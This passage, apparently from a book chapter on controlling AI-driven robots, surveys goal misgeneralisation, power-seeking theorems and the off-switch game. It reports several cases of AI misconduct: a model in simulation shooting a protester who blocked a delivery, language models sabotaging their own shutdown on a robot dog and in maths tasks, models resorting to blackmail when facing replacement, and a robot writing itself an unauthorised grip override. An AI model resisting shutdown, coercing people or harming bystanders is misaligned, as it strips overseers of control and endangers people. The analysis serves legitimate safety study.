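Models with broad skills can also behave very differently when they control the same robot. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five language models in charge of a simulated delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance and then carried on with the delivery, although nobody had asked it to shoot. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Operators can't use these results to estimate how often this would happen in a real warehouse, but the results show that general skill alone doesn't determine how a robot treats the people in its way.

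### Goal misgeneralisation

A robot can acquire a goal that nobody gave it even if its training rewarded exactly the right thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10), and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still dodged obstacles well, so it had kept its skills but was using them to pursue the goal of moving right.

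The definition in the paper compares two explanations of a recorded run τ. One treats the run as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other as the output of a device d that pursues nothing:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is how plausible each candidate is before anyone has seen the run. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new setting, it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. So calling "move right" the agent's goal means only that this description predicts its behaviour better than any description without a goal.

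Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for such a failure. The training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended reward during training but not later. They consider both conditions easy to meet in real problems. A kitchen robot trained only in kitchens with the dirty plates on the left of the sink might learn to wash whatever is on the left. Training it in more kitchens would improve its washing, but wouldn't correct its goal unless some of those kitchens had dirty plates elsewhere.

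In another of their experiments, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. Staying switched on helps a robot do almost anything, so a robot might learn to pursue that for its own sake too, and resist being stopped.

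Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But varying the training in this way requires someone to know which proxy the agent might learn in place of the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so rare levels count for little. The minimax method minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level, so levels where a proxy fails count for more. The results were promising, but according to the paper, current versions don't prevent the failure in all cases.

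Learning after training can also correct a goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, and went for the coin. This result comes from a single game, but it is evidence against assuming that a robot is always easier to control if it stops learning on delivery.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later generalised the problem, proving that if a training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment, a newer finding in which further training a language model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly across many subjects. The resemblance is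 loose, because the agent in CoinRun followed an identifiable proxy, while it is often harder to say what goal, if any, a misaligned language model pursues.

The agent in CoinRun couldn't have resisted being stopped, because the game contains no operator and no off switch. Goal misgeneralisation by itself leads a robot to pursue the wrong goal. It becomes relevant to resistance if the robot can also work out that being stopped would interfere with that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the incentive to avoid human override comes from whichever goal the agent has actually learned, and that this can happen even when the intended goal is ordinary.

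### Why most goals favour staying on

Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument for an incentive to resist shutdown in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot built only to play good chess and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off because it could not win games while off. The same holds for nearly any other goal. Staying on is therefore an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it serves another goal. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling survival "an important instrumental step for many different goals".

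Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021). In a simple example, a robot can either let a person switch it off or stay on and end up in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. Each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution, and the robot chooses the outcome with the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot avoids being switched off with probability 3/4. If n outcomes require staying on, the probability is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

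The theorem itself doesn't need a random draw. It starts from any assignment of rewards and considers the variants that result from swapping rewards between states. If staying on gives access to a suitably larger set of outcomes, then for most of these variants an outcome in that set is best. It rests on several assumptions:

- The world is a finite Markov decision process. It has a limited number of states, the agent knows which one it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action.
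- The agent's policy is optimal for its reward function.
- The rewards attach to states, and the comparison covers all the swapped versions, however odd they would look to a designer.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that decision-makers act optimally. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it to other outcomes. If most of those outcomes require power, most settings lead to power-seeking. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends this prediction to trained systems, but only insofar as learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on.

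### Objections to the argument from instrumental goals

In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Animals have such drives because evolution shaped them to survive and compete, and nobody needs to build them into a machine. This is a good objection to *R.U.R.* and to the expectation that a clever robot will resent its work. It doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which has no drive except to win at chess. Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off.

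The theorem describes most reward functions, but engineers don't choose a robot's goal at random, and the result doesn't carry over to the few reward functions they select. They can reward a robot for stopping when told to. Trained policies are also not optimal. Training adjusts behaviour in the situations that come up, and a policy that clears tables well may never compare staying on with being switched off. This objection seems decisive for a narrow robot, but it is less convincing for one whose planner is a language model, since the planner does compare possible futures when it works out how to complete a task.

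Whether a robot resists being stopped also depends on the kind of goal it has. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses a robot that is unsure whether its next action would help or harm the person it works for. Let U be the action's value to the person. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the person stops it exactly when U is negative, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either. Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 6 on average, and leaving the decision to the person is worth 8. The benefit disappears if the robot is certain about U, and it shrinks if the person often presses the button by mistake. So a robot that favours its own goal can still have a reason to leave the off switch alone, provided that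 its goal is to do what a person wants and it isn't sure what that is.

### Warwick's argument from selection

Robots could also come to resist being stopped without any planning, as Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, suggested in *March of the Machines* (1997). If machines modify themselves, some may happen to change toward what he calls a "will to survive", and these are more likely to resist being turned off. Suppose each robot of one type has a 10% chance of being retired each month, and each robot of a second type, which is slightly harder to switch off, has a 5% chance. After a year, about 28% of the first type and 54% of the second would still be running. If the survivors also pass on their settings, later robots will increasingly resemble the second type.

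Reviewers were unimpressed with the book as a whole. John Durant complained of its anthropomorphism, citing a passage in which Warwick suggests that the chess computer Deep Blue let Garry Kasparov win a match. The argument from selection doesn't rely on such passages, but it does require robots that vary, keep their changes and pass them on, and the ones that are harder to switch off must last longer. Selection can't act on a fleet of identical robots with frozen policies. Operators also select robots themselves, and a company that scraps every robot that is slow to stop selects for robots that stop quickly. Warwick's argument is strongest where robots copy settings from one another and nobody checks how well the copies stop. Unlike Omohundro's argument, it requires the robots to change after they enter service.

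### Palisade's robot dog

Resistance to shutdown was first argued for in theory and has now been observed in experiments, though so far only in staged tests. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* described a language model controlling a real robot dog that had the task of patrolling a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and issued its movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action, which left the model a short time to respond. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation.

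Ten trials are too few to show whether the model behaved differently in a real room than in the simulated one, because they fit any true rate of resistance between about 7% and 65%. Palisade Research's summary also doesn't name the model, which is a serious gap because models differ a great deal in how often they resist shutdown. When the researchers explicitly instructed the model to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 of 100 simulated trials, according to Palisade's announcement of the work.

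The model met all three requirements. It could see the button and connect it with a shutdown, and it could affect whether the shutdown worked. The actions Palisade counted targeted the shutdown itself, so they are much better evidence of resistance than the humanoid's kick in China, which may have hit the remote control by chance. The explicit instruction presumably changed the model's inclination to resist without changing its abilities.

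### Whether unclear instructions explain the results

The robot test followed a series of software experiments whose meaning researchers had already disputed. In these, a model works through a short series of maths problems and is told partway through that asking for the next one will shut its machine down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. A robot maker would naturally put a safety rule in the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model before any user speaks to it. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was there.

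*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a July 2025 post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, offers a simpler explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown than a drive to survive: the models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. The researchers varied the set-up and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

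| Set-up | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems, with no advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

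Any action other than going straight to the shutdown counted as failure, even a harmless attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the rest of the runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs with each of the clarified instructions and in the version where the task was already finished. That version is especially informative because the models could still recognise the shutdown and had lost only their reason to avoid it.

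The model's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In 89% of the cases where it had advance notice and still didn't comply at once, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter objected that the instructions had been clear enough, since a person who had agreed to give up their pen during a maths quiz wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who is told that taking a key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is to get around this.

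BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, later published a one-week replication on its blog that supports the effect of wording. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted with DeepMind's clarified wording, though seeing no resistance in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

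Palisade had less success with clearer wording. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, it tried increasingly firm instructions, up to one that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. When the DeepMind researchers ran Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it also worked less well than theirs, which they took as further evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade responds that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. TRT World reports that models resisted more often when told they would never run again. DeepMind's fourth set-up showed no such effect once shutdown clearly had priority, but its researchers accept that tests this noisy could miss a mild preference for self-preservation.

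The evidence is also uneven across models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) attributes the results of Schlatter et al. largely to one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, and suggests that most of the others' results might count against widespread resistance. This is a good reason not to generalize about "AI". But an operator's robot runs on one particular model, and a low average rate of resistance across thirteen models is little help if that model is one that resists shutdown.

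Researchers agree more about causes than the argument over wording suggests. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a proper survival drive. The DeepMind post describes it as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than a model pursuing its own agenda. A robot could resist being stopped under either description, and a robot dog that blocks its own shutdown to finish a patrol is as hard to stop as one that does so to stay alive.

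How far the behaviour would spread remains in dispute. In the discussion under the post, one side distinguishes a model that avoids being stopped because of its current task from one that tries to preserve itself in every situation. If the goal comes only from the current instruction, this side argues, a person can add a rule that stopping comes first. The other side replies that a model does not need a lasting goal, because it could work out in each session that staying on helps, and that a rule against one instrumental goal leaves the others untouched. The success of DeepMind's wording favours the first view for present models on short tasks, but neither group has tested robots that work for weeks towards a distant goal.

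Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic study in which most of the models tested resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the only conflict was a plan to replace them. Unclear priorities between two instructions can't easily explain this result. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the test scenario.

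### Resistance without learning in deployment

Palisade's summary of the robot test mentions no training during the trials, and language models normally run with fixed parameters. If that was true here, the robot dog's policy was frozen and only its context changed from one moment to the next. Everything it needed to resist shutdown would have come from general training that finished before anyone connected the model to the robot. It wouldn't have had to learn resistance by experiencing shutdowns and being rewarded for avoiding them.

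A robot therefore doesn't need to learn in deployment to resist its operators. The model's behaviour was still learned rather than scripted, but such learning can take place long beforehand and have nothing to do with robots. An earlier finding suggests that ordinary training can even make a model more inclined to resist. Perez and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings of their answers. This came from questionnaires, however, and the 2026 paper warns that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

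An operator can test the stop button on a frozen policy before relying on it, but language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so a few successful tests prove little. The simulated dog resisted in only about half of its trials, so an operator who tried the button once would have had nearly an even chance of seeing it work. At the lower rate of 2 in 100, a robot would pass ten tests in a row about 82% of the time. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take roughly 150 tests without a failure, and another 150 whenever the maker changed the model or its instructions.

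## What a body adds to the problem and what it takes away

A language model ran the robot dog that sometimes blocked its own shutdown, and language models acquire their general abilities without a body. Some researchers had long thought that a machine could become generally intelligent only by sensing and acting in the physical world. If they had been right, the problem of controlling generally intelligent machines would have started with robots.

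### Whether general intelligence needs a body

In 1948 Alan Turing described how one might build a thinking machine by replacing every part of a man with machinery. It would have television cameras, microphones and wheels, and a huge computer would control it remotely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, recounts that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to succeed, but too slow and impractical. Turing suggested first seeing what a "brain" without much of a body could do in games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, reads him as recommending that researchers try both approaches.

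In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so its builders have to connect it to that world through sensors and motors. He based part of his argument on the pace of evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded that moving around and surviving in a changing environment is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once those abilities are in place. He also considered the opposite reading, that evolution sped up because symbols were the key invention, so AI researchers could skip the early stages. He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse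 than physically grounded ones.

Brooks's own robots had very little internal representation. Herbert wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks, although its behaviour modules never sent each other messages. The arm started to search when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. An earlier robot, Allen, sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then scurried away. Its program treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. Anyone who wanted to pick Allen up might have had to chase it, but it would also have moved away from a passer-by or a rolling chair. A robot can therefore be hard to catch even if it doesn't learn and has no representation of what a person wants.

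David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that such methods could go surprisingly far. For example, solving a jigsaw puzzle mostly requires looking in the right place, because a piece that fits never spoils a later move. Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires counting the guests, checking that there are enough cups, and loading the tray so that it survives the walk to the parlour. Kirsh argued that this takes concepts, which are representations that an agent can combine and use to think about situations that aren't in front of it.

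Kirsh's main example was a household robot that makes a midnight snack. A simple robot might open the fridge and take whatever meets its strongest need, with hunger and thirst building up like charge in a capacitor. He called this the refrigerator model of desire. The model fails when taste, diet and comfort all matter at once, because the robot has to weigh them against each other. He also thought that a robot without concepts would struggle to predict what other agents will do, or to prepare for events beyond the range of its sensors.

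To plan resistance to being stopped, a robot must be able to represent events that haven't happened yet. A robot like Herbert can't prepare for a stop that nobody has begun, because it reacts only to what its sensors pick up. If Kirsh is right, any really useful household robot must have some of this ability, though it may still have no inclination to resist.

Brooks accepted that his hypothesis was empirical, and later events count against its strongest form. Language models trained on large amounts of text, with nothing outside the text to explain what it meant, became general enough to plan and converse before developers put them into robots. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, notes that the robots now moving into hospitals and homes run on the same kind of internet-trained models as chatbots. A defender of Brooks could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models'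 knowledge is indirectly grounded. Even if this is right, a machine can become fairly general without a body of its own.

A weaker claim, that physical skill needs physical data, has held up better. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but took about four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and engineers have no established way to record touch, as they have for sound and images. Brooks expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable. Scientific American contrasts his forecast with that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

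Robots have developed general planning before general dexterity. A robot's planner may be able to predict how an emergency stop would affect its task even though its hands still can't reliably light a match.

### Whether a body gives a robot a stake in its own survival

Living things must keep conditions in their bodies, such as temperature and energy, within survivable limits, a process called homeostasis. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose robots that work on a similar principle. They point out that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. In their view, an agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation". *Mind the matter* quotes their unusual starting point of making the robot vulnerable instead of giving it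 more armour.

Man and Damasio expect operators to benefit. Nerdist quotes their prediction that suitable motivation would lead to "better-behaved autonomy". This is plausible for some kinds of self-regulation. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* lists energy, working sensors and motor temperature among the things an artificial agent has to maintain, and most operators would be glad if a robot put down a heavy pan before its motor burned out. But a robot that protects its own body doesn't necessarily protect the people around it, and it might drop the pan at once with a child standing next to it.

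The proposal also seems to build in the self-preservation that Omohundro warned about. His chess robot values staying on only as a means to winning, but a robot with a meta-goal of self-preservation would value staying on for its own sake. Whether such a robot would resist being stopped depends on what it regulates.

Many existing designs regulate something quite modest. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes robots with several drives, each connected to a motivation. For a drive D with activation level L, the motivation M is

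M = 0 if D < L, and M = D + w if D ≥ L

where w reflects what is present around the robot. Suppose that D is the percentage of the battery that is empty, and L is 80. With the battery 60% full, D is 40 and the robot ignores its battery. At 15% full, D is 85, and a charger within view might add 10, which gives a motivation of 95. The robot then heads for the charger unless another motivation is stronger.

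This rule does not address the off switch. A robot whose only goal is to stay charged loses little when it is switched off, because being off also stops it from using up its battery.

A small change in how designers score the robot can reverse this, though. Suppose one robot earns a point for every hour it runs with at least 20% charge, and another loses a point for every hour it spends below 20%. Both have a reason to learn to recharge. But if someone switches them off for eight hours with full batteries, the first misses out on eight points, while the second's score is unaffected. The first robot therefore has a reason to avoid the stop button, if its policy can connect the button with the missing points. The second might even gain from being switched off far from a charger, which is also a problem because Thornley's design task requires that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown.

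A robot that regulates its battery charge can also come into conflict with its operator over things other than the off switch. If the operator puts a chair in front of the charger to keep the robot out of a room, the robot may push the chair aside when its charge runs low. Matthias's robot dog, whose gallop saves battery power, is another example.

Researchers have built real robots with needs of this type. *A biologically inspired decision-making system for the autonomous adaptive behavior* describes an early framework by Arkin and colleagues in which Sony's AIBO chose its behaviour to satisfy artificial physiological needs. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, ran three sets of experiments with a robot that had to "survive in its environment". They gave it different kinds of simulated pleasure and found that even pleasure unrelated to its needs could help it keep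 those needs under control. Survival here means keeping the regulated variables within their limits, so a robot's success at it isn't evidence that the robot would try to stop people from switching it off.

A robot is more likely to have a motive to resist being switched off if it regulates its continued functioning as a whole. *Self-Concern Across Scales* defines self-concern as a system's tendency to return to a range of states consistent with its continued functioning. If a robot's policy treats being switched off as leaving that range, then stopping the robot is the kind of disturbance this tendency corrects. To resist, the robot would still need to recognise that a stop was coming and have some way to prevent it.

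Designers can give a program a stake in its own condition without giving it a physical body. Nor does a body guarantee such a stake, since a scripted factory arm has none. *Need is All You Need* (2022) follows up Man and Damasio's idea with a neural network that sorts objects into classes. The network is placed in a "needful and vulnerable" relation to those objects, which is meant to help it adapt when the rules of its world change.

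### How physical harm raises the stakes

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and divide physical risks into purposeful and accidental harm. Purposeful harm includes somebody manipulating a robot into hurting people. The operator has then lost control to another person, even if the robot has no goal of its own. Accidental harm covers both faults and wrong-goal behaviour, since it can come from broken hardware, a badly specified goal or a failure to understand a situation. One example is a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. They also cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. These increases are worrying, but they don't show that the robots' policies caused the injuries, since a new robot can also change how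 fast people work and where they stand.

For decades factories dealt with this danger by separating people from machines. Engineers could map the path of an arm and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. Barez argues that this doesn't work for robots that make up their plans as they go, in homes and hospitals full of people. In his example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm may be identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. An operator who checks only the movement can't tell these cases apart, and a rule that permits or forbids pouring doesn't separate them either. Tests by Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model that behaves safely in text may not do so when it controls a robot.

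Many robot actions also leave no time for review. A software agent can leave an email in the drafts folder until somebody has read it. A person can approve a robot's plan to pour tea, but whether the pouring is safe may depend on where a child reaches half a second after it starts, when boiling water is already falling and can't be paused for review.

Programs without bodies can also do permanent damage, such as sending money to a thief or publishing a secret, and a person can undo some robot mistakes, such as putting a plate in the wrong cupboard. But software engineers can often make a program's actions reversible by keeping copies of whatever it may change, and they can't do that for physical harm such as an injury to a child's hand.

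### Physical limits on a robot

A body also limits a robot in ways that help its operator. The most obvious limit is energy. In 1990 Brooks was building Attila, a six-legged, 1.6-kilogram robot that was meant to walk for about 30 minutes on its batteries and then recharge from solar cells for about four and a half hours, so it would have been active for about a tenth of the time. A mains charger is much faster, but a mobile robot still has to go back to it, and the operator can unplug the charger.

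Unlike software, robots also wear out. Their joints and cables need replacing, usually by a person with spare parts, so a robot that resisted its operators for months would need somebody to keep repairing it. Motors also limit a robot's strength, so builders can make a household robot too weak to do much harm. This protection weakens as robots get bigger. Brooks points out that a robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy to move in the same way. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it is walking, mainly because it might fall.

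A robot's body is in one place, where people can find it and see what it is doing. Brooks said that his robots were easy to debug because anyone watching could tell at a glance how they were interacting with the world. This is an advantage over a program running on a distant server, but only if somebody is there to watch.

The biggest limit is probably that a body can't be copied like software. Starting another thousand copies of a program may take minutes if the computers are available, but another thousand robots need motors, batteries, a factory, and lorries to deliver them. Perlo and colleagues observe that developers have been slow to pair new models with sufficiently advanced hardware. However, they expect better software to speed up progress in robotics, with fewer human bottlenecks.

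These limits apply to the body, however, and a robot's policy is still software. If the policy runs in a data centre, removing the robot's battery stops the arm but not the policy. If the policy can also access other computers, it may be able to act through them, and the robot's weak motors and single location don't restrict that.

### The same wrong goal in a program, a robot and a fleet

Suppose that a tidying policy has learned to treat anything untouched for a month as rubbish, because this was always true in its training data. One copy runs as a software agent that manages a company's files and deletes 100 a second. Another controls a household robot that throws away one object a minute for two hours a day. The same policy also controls 10,000 such robots in different homes. In each case, one item in a hundred matters to somebody. These figures are hypothetical.

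| | Software agent | One household robot | 10,000 robots sharing one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items thrown away | 360,000 an hour | 120 a day | 1.2 million a day |
| Items that matter | 3,600 an hour | About one a day | 12,000 a day |
| Where the damage happens | Wherever the agent has access | One home | 10,000 homes |
| How people can undo it | Restore a backup | Search one bin | Search 10,000 bins |
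| How people can stop it | Withdraw the agent's access | Switch off one robot | Send a remote command, or switch off every robot by hand |

The software agent does damage fastest, but a company with good backups may lose only an afternoon's work. The single robot is so slow that its owner will probably find a family photograph in the bin before it has thrown away much else. If the robot has shredded the photograph, though, the loss is permanent.

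No robot in the fleet is faster or stronger than the single one. Each still has to recharge after two hours, but if their owners use them at different times of day, more than 800 are working at any moment. One robot would need about 27 years to throw away as much as the fleet does in a day.

The danger depends on both the number of robots and whether they fail together. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of having learned this wrong goal. If 10,000 robots all learned separately, the expected number with the wrong goal is 100, and the chance that more than 150 have it is far below one in a thousand. If they share one model, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that no robot has the wrong goal and a 1% chance that they all do. A repair service that can visit 200 homes a week would deal with 100 faulty robots in a few days, but would need almost a year for 10,000.

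A shared model removes part of the protection that bodies provide. Slow movement, short battery life and a single location keep the harm from each robot small, and people can cope with many small harms if they happen independently. But when every robot has the same wrong goal, the small harms add up before anyone has visited more than a few of the homes where the robots work.

Robots that share a model can still behave differently, because their homes differ and many models choose their actions partly at random. Sharing a model also helps the operator, because one robot's mistake is evidence about all the others. Suppose an error happens once in 10,000 hours of work. The owner of a single robot might wait nearly 14 years to see it, while a company that collects reports from the whole fleet would see it about twice a day. The company could then correct the model for everyone, although a bad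 update could spread just as widely.

Pooling reports works less well if the robots all meet the same unusual situation at once. Robots that have learned to throw away anything untouched for a month might cause little trouble until December, when thousands of families bring their Christmas decorations down from the attic. Most of the fleet may have started throwing the decorations away by the time the first complaints arrive. If the robots depend on a model in one data centre, the company can at least cut them all off at once, but more than 800 of them may be in the middle of a task when it does, some on the stairs and some carrying hot water.

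## How robots change after they are deployed

When a company corrects the model that its robots share, it changes machines that people have already tested and got used to. Robots can also change without an update from their maker. Their surroundings can shift while their policy stays the same, their memory or library of skills can grow, and their parameters can change through practice. These four ways of changing differ in who decides on the change, what record it leaves, and whether anybody can undo it.

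| What changes | Who decides | What record remains | How people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings, while the policy stays frozen | Nobody in particular | Camera recordings, if the operator keeps them | Restore the surroundings or retrain the robot |
| The memory or skill library | The robot's software, under rules its makers wrote | The entries, often in readable words or code | Delete an entry, unless later ones depend on it |
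| The parameters, through an update from the maker | The maker, though the operator may be able to postpone it | A version number and the old parameters | Reinstall the old version, if the maker still supports it |
| The parameters, through the robot's own practice | The training procedure, with nobody approving each change | Saved copies of the parameters, which nobody can read | Return to the last good copy |

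Updates and practice alter the parameters θ, while a growing memory alters only the context C.

### A frozen policy in changing surroundings

The conditions a kitchen robot works in change even if its software doesn't. The owners buy glass plates, the winter sun comes in at a lower angle, and the gripper pads wear down. Radcliffe and Green (2026) quote Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at the Australian research agency CSIRO, who points out that each attempt a robot makes also changes the starting conditions for the next one.

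Small differences matter because errors compound. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations learns what to do in the situations the demonstrators encountered. Skilled people rarely let a plate slip to the edge of the gripper, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover when it does. A slight mistake therefore puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

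Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave a bound on this effect in 2010. Let a task have T steps, and let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step in familiar situations. In the worst case the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so every later step goes wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most of order T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this gives

T²ε = 100² × 0.001 = 10

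The bound is somewhat pessimistic even for a robot that never recovers. Such a robot has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during the task, and on average it loses half the task when it does, which comes to about five wrong steps.

In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, introduced DAgger, a method for reducing these errors. It lets the policy act, asks an expert what the policy should have done in each situation it reached, and retrains the policy on the answers. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches, and single mistakes are easy to recover from, the expected number of wrong steps is of order Tε. In the example this is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The two bounds differ by a factor of T, so correcting a policy on its own mistakes matters most in long tasks.

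An experiment by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot fits this theory. According to *SOP* (2026), adding 80 hours of human demonstrations to a policy's training raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice, during which people could take over when the robot was failing, raised another policy's success rate from 57.1% to 80.0%.

A frozen policy is not corrected after delivery. If changes in the kitchen where the robot works raise its error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.005, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake falls from 90% to 61%. Because the policy itself hasn't changed, the operator gets no warning from an update notice or a new version number.

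### Memories and skills that accumulate

ASPIRE, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, writes short programs for robot skills, learns from what happens when a robot runs them, and keeps the ones that pass testing. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised its success rate on long, unfamiliar tasks from 4% to 31% with no person involved. The paper also points out that the published system does not limit what a new skill may do and has no procedure for authorising one.

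An operator can read a skill library, unlike a network's parameters, but the important entries may look harmless. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that notes, "the glass shelf flexes, grip lower", which is a sensible local correction. If the robot's software later condenses several such notes into the rule "override grip limits when uncertain", the robot gains a permission that nobody granted. An operator who reads hundreds of notes about shelves and cups could easily miss that rule.

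Deleting the rule may not be enough, because other skills may already rely on it. If the operator deletes it without keeping a record, investigators may be unable to work out why the robot crushed a glass the week before. Qin and colleagues therefore want robots to log every deletion, even when the content itself must be erased, for example under a court order.

### Updates that the maker trains in batches

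In *π*0.6*, Physical Intelligence describes in detail how to update a robot's policy, the network that controls it, from experience (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Robots attempt a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. The policy then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with each action labeled by whether it helped.

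The label depends on the action's advantage, which measures whether things went better than expected. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. If success is nearly certain, the value V of a situation is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps. The advantage over a short stretch of work is

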